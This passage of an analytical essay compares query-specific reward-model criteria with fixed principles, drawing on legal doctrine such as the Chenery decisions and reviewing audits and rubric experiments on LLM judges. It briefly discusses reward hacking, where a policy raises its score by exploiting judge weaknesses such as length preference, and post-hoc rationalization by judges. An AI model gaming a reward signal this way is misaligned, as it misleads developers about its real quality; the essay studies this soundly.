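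Sunstein also observes that clear rules help people who want to evade them. A policy can similarly raise its score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, model a state that lacks the resources to enforce all its laws. When the state fails to enforce a rule, people get a fairly clear signal and can break the rule to some extent without being punished. When it fails to enforce a standard, the signal is noisier, so some people comply even though the state wouldn't have punished them.

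This suggests varying criteria might make a reward model harder to exploit. But a policy gets feedback on far more attempts than any driver does, so it may find a weakness despite the noise. Varying the criteria also doesn't protect against a weakness they all share, such as a preference for length.

Sunstein also worries that strict rules hide discretion. If the law fixes the sentence for each crime, prosecutors can still influence the sentence by choosing the charge. The judge with the fixed list "be helpful, be honest, avoid harm" has similar discretion over what "helpful" means. Query-specific criteria make that decision visible, but only if the score was based on the written criteria. Sunstein doesn't want to abolish rules. He thinks the choice between rules and case-by-case judgment should depend on how often each goes wrong in a given setting.

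Ronald Dworkin disputed the idea that judges without an applicable rule must invent one. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), he discussed *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that a rule either decides a case or doesn't apply, while a judge must weigh a principle against others.

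On this view, "sets a deadline" could be what the older principle "be helpful" requires of a letter demanding money, rather than a new norm. Query-specific criteria would then be less arbitrary than they look. The view also suggests asking a reward model to derive each criterion from a published principle.

The weakness of this suggestion is that "be helpful" supports too many criteria. A model can derive "sets a deadline", "cites the statute" and "conveys the hardship" from it, and Dworkin's theory provides no scale for weighing them. The judges in *Riggs* disagreed about the result. Deriving criteria from a general principle is useful when it rules some out, and that requires a fairly specific principle.

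### The Chenery decisions

In the 1940s, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled twice on how far a government agency may decide a case without an existing rule. Both rulings concerned the same stock purchases.

Federal Water Service Corporation owned companies that supplied water, gas and electricity in thirteen states. A 1935 law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganization. Between November 1937 and June 1940, while the SEC was considering the company's plans, its managers bought about 8% of its preferred stock on the open market. One of them, C. T. Chenery, bought more than two thirds of these shares. The managers paid about $328,000 for the shares, which the plan would have converted into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million in a new company.

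The SEC found no fraud, but it ruled that managers had a duty not to trade in the company's stock during a reorganization. It required them to give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already established.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this order by four votes to three in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The SEC's stated ground failed because courts had never forbidden managers to buy their company's stock merely because they were managers. The SEC's lawyers offered another ground, the agency's long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganization. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that the SEC could have acted on this ground, but it hadn't, and he wrote that the Court must judge the SEC by what it did, "not by what it might have done".

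Frankfurter distinguished agencies from lower courts. An appeals court usually upholds a lower court's correct result even when the reason given was wrong, because it can supply the right legal reason itself and sending the case back would be wasteful. But Congress had entrusted the judgment about reorganizations to the SEC, so no court could make it instead. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. Agencies therefore face a stricter requirement than legislatures or lower courts.

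Justice Hugo Black dissented, complaining that the Court was merely making the SEC "use more words". In February 1945 the SEC reached the same result for different reasons, now relying on the terms of the 1935 law, such as "fair and equitable", and on its own experience. Managers control a company's accounts, its dividend policy and the timing of a reorganization. The SEC argued that managers who are buying stock have a motive to use these powers to keep the price low.

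In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this second order. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote that agencies should make general rules "as much as possible" but must also be free to announce a new standard while deciding a case. An agency may not have foreseen a problem, may have too little experience with it to commit to a firm rule, or may face a problem that varies too much for any general rule. Murphy admitted that the new standard applied to purchases made years earlier, but he thought courts should weigh the harm of applying a standard retroactively against the harm of allowing a result that defeats the statute's purpose.

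Justice Robert Jackson wrote a furious dissent, which Frankfurter joined. Jackson pointed out that the SEC was relying on its accumulated experience to solve a problem it had never faced. No law had prohibited the purchases when the managers made them. The SEC also hadn't committed itself to a rule for the future, because it thought an inflexible one might be unfair. Jackson thought this let the SEC take people's stock in one case and overlook the same conduct in another. Frankfurter (1946) had already complained in a letter that none of the SEC's considerations would govern "the same case tomorrow".

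They object to inconsistency as well as lack of notice, since even a manager who read the SEC's decision carefully couldn't be sure what the agency would do next time. Lawson and Postell (2024) add that only four justices, including Murphy, supported his opinion, and argue for a strong presumption against agencies that make law by deciding cases.

The requirement from 1943 has had firmer support. *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) concerned the head of a Michigan bank, whom the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had fined and barred from the industry. An appeals court found two legal errors in the agency's decision but upheld it after reviewing the evidence itself. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, because a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave. *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order* (Howe, 2023) reported that even the government agreed that the case should have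 gone back to the agency.

The Court allowed exceptions only "in rare circumstances", according to Willamette Law Online's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023). A writer for the law blog Notice & Comment objected that strictness has drawbacks, and that lower courts sensibly avoid sending a case back when the agency would clearly reach the same decision again. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Court left more room for harmless errors.

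The decisions of 1943 and 1947 are compatible because they deal with different problems. An agency may apply a norm that nobody had announced when the conduct took place, but it may not defend its decision with a reason it adopted only afterwards. A reward model can have either problem without the other. If it writes the criterion "sets a deadline" after reading both letters and then scores them by it, the norm is new, but the reason accompanies the decision. If a scalar reward model prefers letter B and an engineer then asks a second model to explain why, the reason comes too late, even if the norm is familiar.

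The 1943 requirement gives less protection against post-hoc rationalization than it seems to, because an agency must state its reasons when it decides, but courts don't normally investigate whether those reasons produced the decision. An official could decide on a hunch, write a respectable justification the same afternoon, and satisfy the requirement. A response-aware reward model can do the same within a single output. Having the reasons on record makes a test possible but doesn't show that the reasons were genuine.

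### Who needs notice?

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* discusses a former Montana law that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed by day but set no numerical limit. The state's highest court struck it down because it gave drivers too little notice. Under such a law, a driver can be fined for misjudging what a court will call reasonable. When a reward model makes up a criterion, it's less clear who faces a similar risk.

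The policy doesn't need notice in this sense, because it learns what earns reward from scores, not from reading the criteria. Unlike Chenery when he bought his shares, it has made no plans that a new criterion could upset. Jackson's objection to retroactive norms therefore mostly doesn't apply. Kaplow's point that people follow rules better when they can easily learn what the rules require still applies in a changed form, since the scores have to be consistent enough for the policy to learn from them. If a deadline raises one deposit letter's score and lowers the next one's for no good reason, the effects on the policy partly cancel out.

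Developers need notice because they have to decide whether to start a training run and what behavior to expect from it, and they can't read criteria that don't exist yet. According to the article about Montana, though, cheap computation makes standards less uncertain, since people can use it to predict how a court will apply them. Developers are in an even better position because they can run the reward model itself on thousands of sample answers before training starts. But the policy changes during training and may start to write answers unlike any in the sample. If the criteria are response-aware, new kinds of answers can also lead to new criteria.

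Auditors can do much of their work afterwards if they have a complete record of the criteria, the scores and the order in which the model produced them. In 1943 the Court objected to having to "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action", as Murphy's opinion later put it. An auditor who has only a number from a scalar reward model is in the same position. A published guideline for writing criteria also helps, because without one an auditor can't tell when the model has departed from normal practice.

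A reward model affects users only through the policy it is used to train. The tenant, for example, may get a letter full of citations because the reward model gave such letters high scores. A list of criteria gives her useful notice only if the trained policy behaves accordingly. She also has an interest in consistency, since another tenant with the same problem should get equally good help.

### Judging without appeals or precedent

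The losing side in a lawsuit has a reason to challenge a bad criterion and can usually appeal. If a reward model adds the criterion "cites the statute" and prefers letter B, nobody argues for letter A, and training continues with that verdict unless a developer happens to check it. With five million verdicts, an error rate of 1% means 50,000 wrong ones, and people can read only a small share of the verdicts.

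The lack of precedent weakens one of Murphy's arguments for deciding case by case. He wanted agencies to gain experience before they committed to a rule. An agency can learn from its earlier decisions, and the people it regulates can cite them. A reward model that discards its criteria after each query gains no such experience, so its criteria for the millionth deposit letter may be no better than those for the first. Developers could change this by storing criteria and reusing those that work well. Murphy's other arguments don't depend on keeping a record. Some requests are impossible to foresee, and some tasks vary too much for one list of criteria.

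The 1943 decision also raises the question of whether a reward model is more like a lower court or an agency. DeepSeek's training treats it like a lower court, because the reward depends only on the verdict. That is reasonable if only the verdict matters and somebody already knows the right one. But developers build reward models to judge new answers that have no labels, which makes a reward model more like an agency that exercises delegated judgment. Bad reasoning that leads to the right verdict on one answer can lead to the wrong verdict on another, so it makes sense to assess the reasons as well, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues did by adding a separate reward for correct findings on each criterion.

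The SEC took away the managers' profit without accusing them of bad faith or requiring proof of misconduct. It thought that their wish to buy cheaply could influence their decisions "even though subconsciously", and that nobody could prove afterwards that it hadn't. Freezing the criteria before the model sees the answers is a similar precaution, but it loses any good criterion that only the answers would have suggested.

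This precaution appealed to the SEC because the agency couldn't rerun the reorganization with managers who owned no stock, but developers can rerun a reward model, for instance with the citations removed from letter B. If such tests reveal little rationalization, developers have less reason to give up the criteria that come from reading the answers.

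## Audits of fixed principles: how much they leave to the judge

Critics of case-by-case criteria usually assume the alternative is a fixed list. Their objection is weaker if a judge with a fixed list still makes most of the decisions. Several teams have tried to measure how much such lists determine a judge's decisions.

### When principles conflict or are silent

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, audited two public collections of human preferences about chatbot answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They took 21 principles from an Anthropic project that asked the public for rules, and used GPT-4o to label which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favored.

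Pairs of answers fall into three groups. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favors one answer and none favors the other, conflict if two principles favor different answers, and indifference if no principle favors either. The annotator has to use discretion in cases of conflict or indifference. Conflict occurred in 15–20% of the audited pairs. Adding principles wouldn't necessarily reduce the need for discretion, because it makes indifference less common but creates more chances for conflict.

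To see how annotators rank the principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often annotators sided with each principle in a pair when the two conflicted. They then gave every principle a weight, using the same formula that turns reward scores into preference probabilities. If annotators side with "avoid racism and sexism" over "be helpful" in 88% of conflicts, for example, the weights differ by about 2. The HH-RLHF annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, but no principle won every time.

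The researchers compared two annotators by calculating the share of principle pairs that the two ranked in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, and unrelated rankings score about 50% on average. The table shows how far each model's ranking was from the human one.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
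| Most downloaded reward model | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 before reward training | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 after reward training | 71.2% | 51.9% |

The 21 principles form 210 pairs, and even the closest reward model reversed about 30 of them. The PKU annotators also marked which answer was safer, and the ranking of principles implied by those safety labels differed from the ranking implied by their overall preferences on 32.1% of pairs. Most of the reward models were therefore closer to people's overall preferences than people's own safety labels were.

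The last two rows are more worrying for anyone who trains with reward models, because Llama-3 didn't learn the human ranking from reward models that had learned it fairly well. However, the researchers measured Llama-3's ranking by asking it which of two answers was better, so its writing may have changed more than these figures suggest.

Buyl and colleagues also report that when there was a consensus among the principles, people chose against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Nobody had asked the annotators to follow these 21 principles, and a single principle can count as a "consensus" if the other twenty favor neither response. GPT-4o also decided which response each principle favored, which is presumably why it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time when it acted as an annotator. The 28.9%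 is mostly evidence that the list leaves out things those people cared about.

### One list, several verdicts

Even if everyone agrees on which response each principle favors, someone still has to combine the results. Suppose a judge compares two letters using a fixed list of three principles: "be concise", "propose a next step" and "support claims with sources". Letter A wins on the first two and letter B on the third. A wins by majority vote, but a judge who cares most about sources can pick B without departing from the list.

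Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much results depend on the way principles are applied. They had language models derive lists of principles from human preferences, then applied each list in two ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a program counted how many principles favored each answer. The two methods agreed on 73% of comparisons, or 78% with improved principles, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

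The judge also matched human choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the vote. With improved principles, this lead shrank to about one percentage point. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the judge's accuracy came from its own unstated preferences. This is good evidence of hidden discretion, since a developer who saw only the 64.5% would have attributed all of that accuracy to the listed principles.

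Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favored 72% of the time. But a single model agreed with itself only about 81% of the time on a second run, so much of the disagreement may be random variation between runs.

### Twelve ways to read a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from law to study how models interpret rules. The researchers turned 56 of Anthropic's principles for its Claude models into yes-or-no rules and applied them to real chatbot conversations.

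In one experiment, five models judged whether responses complied with 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Even infrequent individual disagreement can produce splits this often: five independent judges who each depart from the usual answer 13% of the time would split in half of all cases. For two rules, the models split in over 85% of conversations. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

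The rewording probably caused some of this disagreement. Under Anthropic's principles, a judge picks which of two responses is better in some respect, whereas under the new rules a judge decides whether a single response complies. Judges could reasonably differ, for example, on whether a recipe for lentil soup breaks a rule about recognizing people's right to equality.

The researchers then told all five models to follow the same interpretive strategy. They tried twelve strategies, adapted from the principles judges use to read statutes. A "narrow" strategy, for example, means keeping to the text, while a "broad" one means following the rule's purpose. Naming a strategy usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but the effect varied by rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve strategies reduced disagreement on balance.

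In a separate experiment, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied all twelve strategies to each rule. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly. For "minimize overall threats to humanity", entropy averaged 0.413, about the same as if one of the twelve readings differed from the rest in every conversation. After another model rewrote the rule, the average fell to 0.033, as if one reading differed in one conversation out of twelve. For the five rules with the most disagreement, entropy ranged from 0.265 to 0.413 before rewriting and from 0.016 to 0.096 after.

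Some of this agreement came from making rules less demanding. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, but its revision only forbids them to "promote or condone" it. The soup recipe arguably fails the original rule but clearly passes the revision. Most people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that meanings can shift and that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

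Another limit of this method is that testing one model can miss disagreement between models. Within Qwen, the equality rule was the most stable of the 56 rules, with entropy never above 0.029 whichever strategies the researchers combined, but across the five models it was among the most disputed. A developer who tested it on Qwen alone would have thought the wording was clear. The rewritten rules may have the same problem, because the researchers tested them only on Qwen.

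### Whether more detail helps

Judges can disagree often even when the rules are long and detailed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's behavior specification and asked whether 5,000 responses complied. Each pair of models agreed on only 68–77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The researchers had designed the requests to force trade-offs between values, so judges would probably agree more on ordinary requests.

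In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided it. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant, partly because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Their verdicts on the same text differed over whether an omission can make a response inaccurate.

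Much longer definitions of much narrower categories have worked better. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested their employer Cisco's method for labeling harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and specifies how to label edge cases, such as fiction without a real target. Two models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when using paragraph-length definitions, while the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 when using the long ones. The long definitions reduced disagreement by as much as 57-fold.

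Most of these conversations were harmless and easy to label, which helps explain the low numbers. On a harder set, three models reading the long definition of nonviolent crime did not all agree on the label in 84 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 301 for three people reading the same document.

These results show that a fixed text can settle a great deal. But Berlin and Swanda achieved this by finding conversations on which models disagreed and adding a ruling for each kind of case, which was possible because harassment is one bounded category. A general-purpose reward model also has to judge deposit letters, eulogies and travel plans, and nobody is likely to write 300 lines on each.

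### Why principles need interpreting

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a philosophical reason to expect gaps in any list of principles. A general principle leaves open which facts matter, how broadly to read it, and how to weigh it against other principles. Adding a principle about interpretation doesn't close the gap, since someone has to interpret that one too. Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point about the rules courts use to read statutes.

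The argument is convincing against anyone who expects a list to decide every case by itself. But it applies to any criterion written in words, so it gives no reason to prefer fixed criteria or query-specific ones. Even with a criterion as specific as "sets a deadline", a judge must decide whether "please pay promptly" counts. The argument also doesn't show how many cases a list leaves undecided. Razeghi relies on Buyl and colleagues for that, and Cisco's results suggest that the number can be small in a narrow field.

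Razeghi's more original point is that audits use fixed pairs of answers, while a model in use writes its own. For example, it might ask the tenant which state she lives in instead of drafting a letter. Razeghi proves a limit on how far a model's average performance in use can differ from its performance on the fixed answers. The limit grows with the difference between the two sets of answers, so an audit guarantees little when they differ a lot. This can happen with a reward model because the policy's answers change during training.

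Caputo looks for a remedy in legal theory. He compares Constitutional AI to Dworkin's judge, who reads rules in light of the principles behind them, and case-based alignment, in which human decisions about sample cases guide a model, to Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. He proposes combining the two, using higher-level principles to decide which value prevails in a conflict and worked cases to show what each principle means.

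This correctly identifies what Constitutional AI lacks, since a flat list gives no order of priority, but it is weaker as a solution. Caputo reports that Dworkin's judge ends up relying on "rules of thumb" when principles clash, and that Sunstein concedes analogy needs criteria it can't supply. Suppose a developer stores the decision that a deadline mattered more than citations in a letter demanding a deposit back. The next user wants to write to an insurer that refused her claim. Both letters demand money, but an insurer may care much more about the exact policy clause. The stored case can't settle which similarity matters. Caputo accepts that only experiments can show which of his proposals would work.

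### Hidden and written discretion

A judge that applies "be helpful" to the landlord letters doesn't have to say what it thinks makes a letter helpful. A criterion such as "sets a deadline" makes this explicit, so the tenant could object that deadlines don't matter or check whether each letter has one.

For a single verdict, the written criterion is easier to inspect. But a judge can also explain how it applied a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues' judges did this, and their explanations revealed the disagreement about omissions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing reasons down, which doesn't require inventing new criteria.

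A fixed list of principles is easier to audit over thousands of verdicts. Buyl and colleagues could infer a ranking only because the same 21 principles kept coming up. If each query has its own criteria, "sets a deadline" may conflict with "cites the statute" only a few times. To infer a ranking, an auditor would first have to sort the criteria into common categories, which also takes discretion.

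Query-specific criteria also add a decision, because the model must choose what to look for before judging whether the answer has it. A concrete criterion such as "sets a deadline" probably leaves less room for interpretation in that judgment than "be helpful" does. None of these audits tested this by giving the same judge both kinds of criteria for the same answers. The five models in He and colleagues' panel had to answer yes or no without explanation, so their results can't show whether written reasons would have revealed why they disagreed.

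The audits also didn't measure how easily people can find mistakes. Researchers could plant errors in a set of verdicts, give some reviewers explanations based on a fixed list and others explanations based on query-specific criteria, and compare how many errors each group finds. Even this test would only cover errors visible in the stated reasons. If those reasons are post-hoc rationalizations, a plausible criterion could mislead a reviewer more than a bare score would.

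## Accuracy experiments: judging with and without self-written criteria

To test whether self-written criteria improve a judge's verdicts, researchers can have the judge compare the same pairs of answers with and without the criteria and count how often it picks the better answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this on JudgeBench, where the better answer is the correct one, and on PPE, a collection of about 10,200 human preferences. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues) used RewardBench, and *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara) used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is the more polished one. Random guessing would score about 50% on each test.

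| Test | Judge | No criteria | Self-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | GPT-4o | 55.6 | 42.9 |
| PPE | GPT-4o | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| RewardBench | Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| RewardBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.7 | 88.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard part | Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 |
| RM-Bench, hard part | Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 |

The criteria lowered accuracy in five of these six comparisons and raised it by only 1.4 points in the other. In *RubricBench*, by contrast, self-written criteria helped all seven judges in the main comparison, and human-written criteria helped far more.

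### Good and bad rubrics for the same answers

Kawabata and Sugawara used two judge models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 labeled comparisons. The rubrics were response-aware, meaning the model that wrote them saw both answers. For each comparison, the researchers measured how much one rubric changed the probability the judge gave to the labeled answer. Most changes were close to zero.

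This could mean the judges ignored the rubrics, or that few rubrics were good enough to help. To tell which, the researchers sampled five rubrics for each comparison and had GPT-5 grade them from 1 to 5. They kept 300 comparisons that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2). The RM-Bench figures above come from these 300, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

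Good rubrics raised accuracy to 58.5% for Tulu3-8B and 74.7% for Qwen3-8B, gains of 8.2 and 13.6 points. Bad rubrics cut it to 39.6% and 49.3%, so the judges were clearly using the rubrics. But the good and bad results average about 49% for Tulu3-8B and 62% for Qwen3-8B, close to what each judge achieved with no rubric. This is what we would expect if some rubrics push the judge toward the right answer and others toward the wrong one, and GPT-5 sorted them on that basis.

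GPT-5 had access to both answers when it graded the rubrics, but not to the label showing which was better. Its instructions were to give the lowest grade only to rubrics that would lead to the wrong judgment, and the highest only to those that would reliably lead to the right one. It therefore had to judge which answer was better before it could grade a rubric. Because GPT-5 is a much stronger model than either judge, some of the gain may come from its verdicts, much as DeepSeek's filtered principles may have benefited from the answer key.

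### Training a judge to reject misleading rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a judge to decide for itself whether to trust a rubric. Their method needs examples of helpful and misleading rubrics, and it finds them by measuring each rubric's effect on the judge's margin:

margin = ln(probability of the labeled answer ÷ probability of the other answer)

A rubric is helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric. It is misleading if its margin is below both. Suppose that letter A is the labeled winner in the landlord example, and that the judge gives it a 60% chance of being better when there is no rubric:

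| Rubric | Probability of A | Margin | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | – |
| "Sets a deadline" | 80% | 1.39 | Helpful |
| "Keeps a civil tone" | 55% | 0.20 | Neither |
| "Cites the statute" | 30% | −0.85 | Misleading |

For each training comparison, the untrained model wrote 16 rubrics, with up to five more rounds if necessary, and the researchers kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They found both kinds for 4,903 of 5,000 comparisons with Tulu3-8B and 4,648 with Qwen3-8B. So in over 90% of comparisons, a model could write one rubric that led it to the right answer and another that led it to the wrong one. This suggests that a verdict can depend heavily on which rubric the model happens to write, but because the researchers selected the extremes of many attempts, the results don't measure how often a single rubric reverses a verdict.

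The rubric writer learns to prefer the helpful rubrics. The judge learns to label each rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before it gives a verdict. It receives 60% of its reward for the correct verdict, 30% for the correct label, and 10% for the right format. When the trained judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and generates a new verdict without one.

Across four benchmarks, judges that wrote their own rubrics were more accurate on average than similarly trained judges without rubrics, scoring 58.3% versus 55.0% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% versus 74.7% for Qwen3-8B. Judges with rubrics use about 2.5 times as much text per verdict, so the researchers also let the judges without rubrics vote over more runs. With equal computation, the judges with rubrics were still about two to three points ahead on RewardBench.

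The ability to reject rubrics was most useful when many were bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu3-8B was less reliable at rejecting bad rubrics and sometimes rejected good ones. When 90% of the rubrics were good, it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge.

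### Rubrics that people wrote

*RubricBench* avoids grading rubrics by their effect on the verdict. Two annotators each wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions from the request, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined the questions both annotators agreed on. The judges also wrote their own rubrics from the request alone, so both kinds are frozen criteria.

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs from existing preference collections. The researchers kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions: the request had several requirements, some of them unstated; the rejected answer looked better on the surface, for example by being at least 1.5 times as long; or the answers contained faulty reasoning that a judge couldn't detect from the conclusion alone.

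| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubrics, while the other six judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, and about 27 for most judges. Because the annotators hadn't seen the answers, the gain from human rubrics is the best evidence that criteria for a single query can greatly improve accuracy.

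The gap was especially wide for safety. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25–29% of safety pairs correctly with various kinds of self-written rubric and 89–91% with human-written ones, which stated when a model should refuse.

In another example, a user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the calculation, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate.

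More computation did not close the gap between self-written and human criteria. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics didn't help either. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two of the human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

A formula from Shen and colleagues helps explain why longer lists may add so little. If every criterion is equally informative and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, then *m* criteria count as much as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones in their upper limit on the judge's error rate. When *ρ* is 0.5, ten criteria are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. If a model writes 32 rubrics with the same blind spot, the extra 31 add little. The formula also assumes that every criterion points in the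 right direction on average, so it doesn't cover misleading ones.

### When a rubric contains the answer

In the version that did so badly on JudgeBench, GPT-4o wrote its rubrics from the request alone. Poor criteria are probably only part of the reason for the drop. GPT-4o simply chose an answer when it had no rubric, but when it had one, it checked each answer against each criterion separately, under instructions not to use outside knowledge. Those instructions are a severe handicap when the task is to find the correct answer to a question about physics or law. Two answers can also tie by satisfying the same criteria, and the method then selects neither, which may help explain how GPT-4o scored below 50%.

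Shen and colleagues also let the rubric writer see eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy rose to 66.8% on JudgeBench, above the 55.6% with no rubric. On PPE it reached 64.7%, still below the 67.1% with no rubric. The samples seem to have helped most on questions with right or wrong answers.

One likely reason is that the rubric can give the judge a correct answer taken from the samples. The rubric writer's instructions recommend criteria that contain everything needed to check them, such as "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". In a math example from *C2*, the rubric gives 72 as the correct value and 120, the value in the rejected answer, as an example of an incorrect one, so the judge only has to look for the number.

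*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested the effects of criteria and answers separately on twelve exam questions. Six judges graded the same work with a full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Agreement between the judges, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. On these questions, adding criteria to the official answer did not measurably increase agreement. The study had no human graders, so it did not measure accuracy.

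The same explanation may apply when a stronger model writes the rubric. Tulu3-8B averaged 55.0% on the four benchmarks Kawabata and Sugawara used without a rubric, 52.8% with its own, and 70.4% with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B had both answers when it wrote the rubrics, so they may have contained better criteria, its own verdict, or both.

Besides showing samples, Shen and colleagues' full method splits any criterion that more than two of the eight samples satisfy into narrower ones, removes duplicates and criteria that favor a weak model's answers, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with one another. GPT-4o scored 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on PPE with this method. Its JudgeBench score was 62.3% when the samples came from GPT-4o alone, so much of the gain there depended on Gemini's answers. The improvement on PPE is more encouraging for criteria themselves,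 since human preferences usually can't be reduced to a correct answer.

### One guide for many queries

The results so far compare query-specific criteria with no criteria. Yue and colleagues also tested a kind of fixed criteria. They used one guide for every query in a given domain, such as math or safety. To create each guide, a strong model studied 100 labeled comparisons from the domain, proposed several judging procedures, and added principles to the procedures that worked best.

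On RewardBench 2, which mostly asks for the best of four answers, the results were:

| Judge | No guidance | Self-written rubric | Domain guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 50.6 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 68.7 | 86.8 |

The fixed guides scored 18 to 20 points higher than the self-written rubrics. Only the guides drew on labeled examples from the same benchmark, so part of the gap may come from fitting the guides to that benchmark. But a developer who has 100 labeled examples can use them in the same way, so the result is a real challenge to writing new criteria for every query.

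Yue and colleagues also had a model classify cases in which Qwen3-8B went wrong with its own rubrics. It attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. The researchers think these problems arise mainly because the rubric writer doesn't see the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the writer in *C2* saw both answers and its unselected rubrics still gave little or no benefit.

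Overly strict criteria can also go unnoticed when a test uses only flawed reports. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a set of six hand-written checks and a set of twelve model-written checks both caught every flawed report, but the hand-written set passed 95.8% of correct reports and the model-written set passed 4.2%. Presenting either set as a paragraph instead of a checklist made almost no difference.

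### A medical comparison with little change

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers using a fixed rubric of accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. On 100 of the questions, the same models also ranked the answers without the rubric. The two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs and had the same top answer 87.1% of the time.

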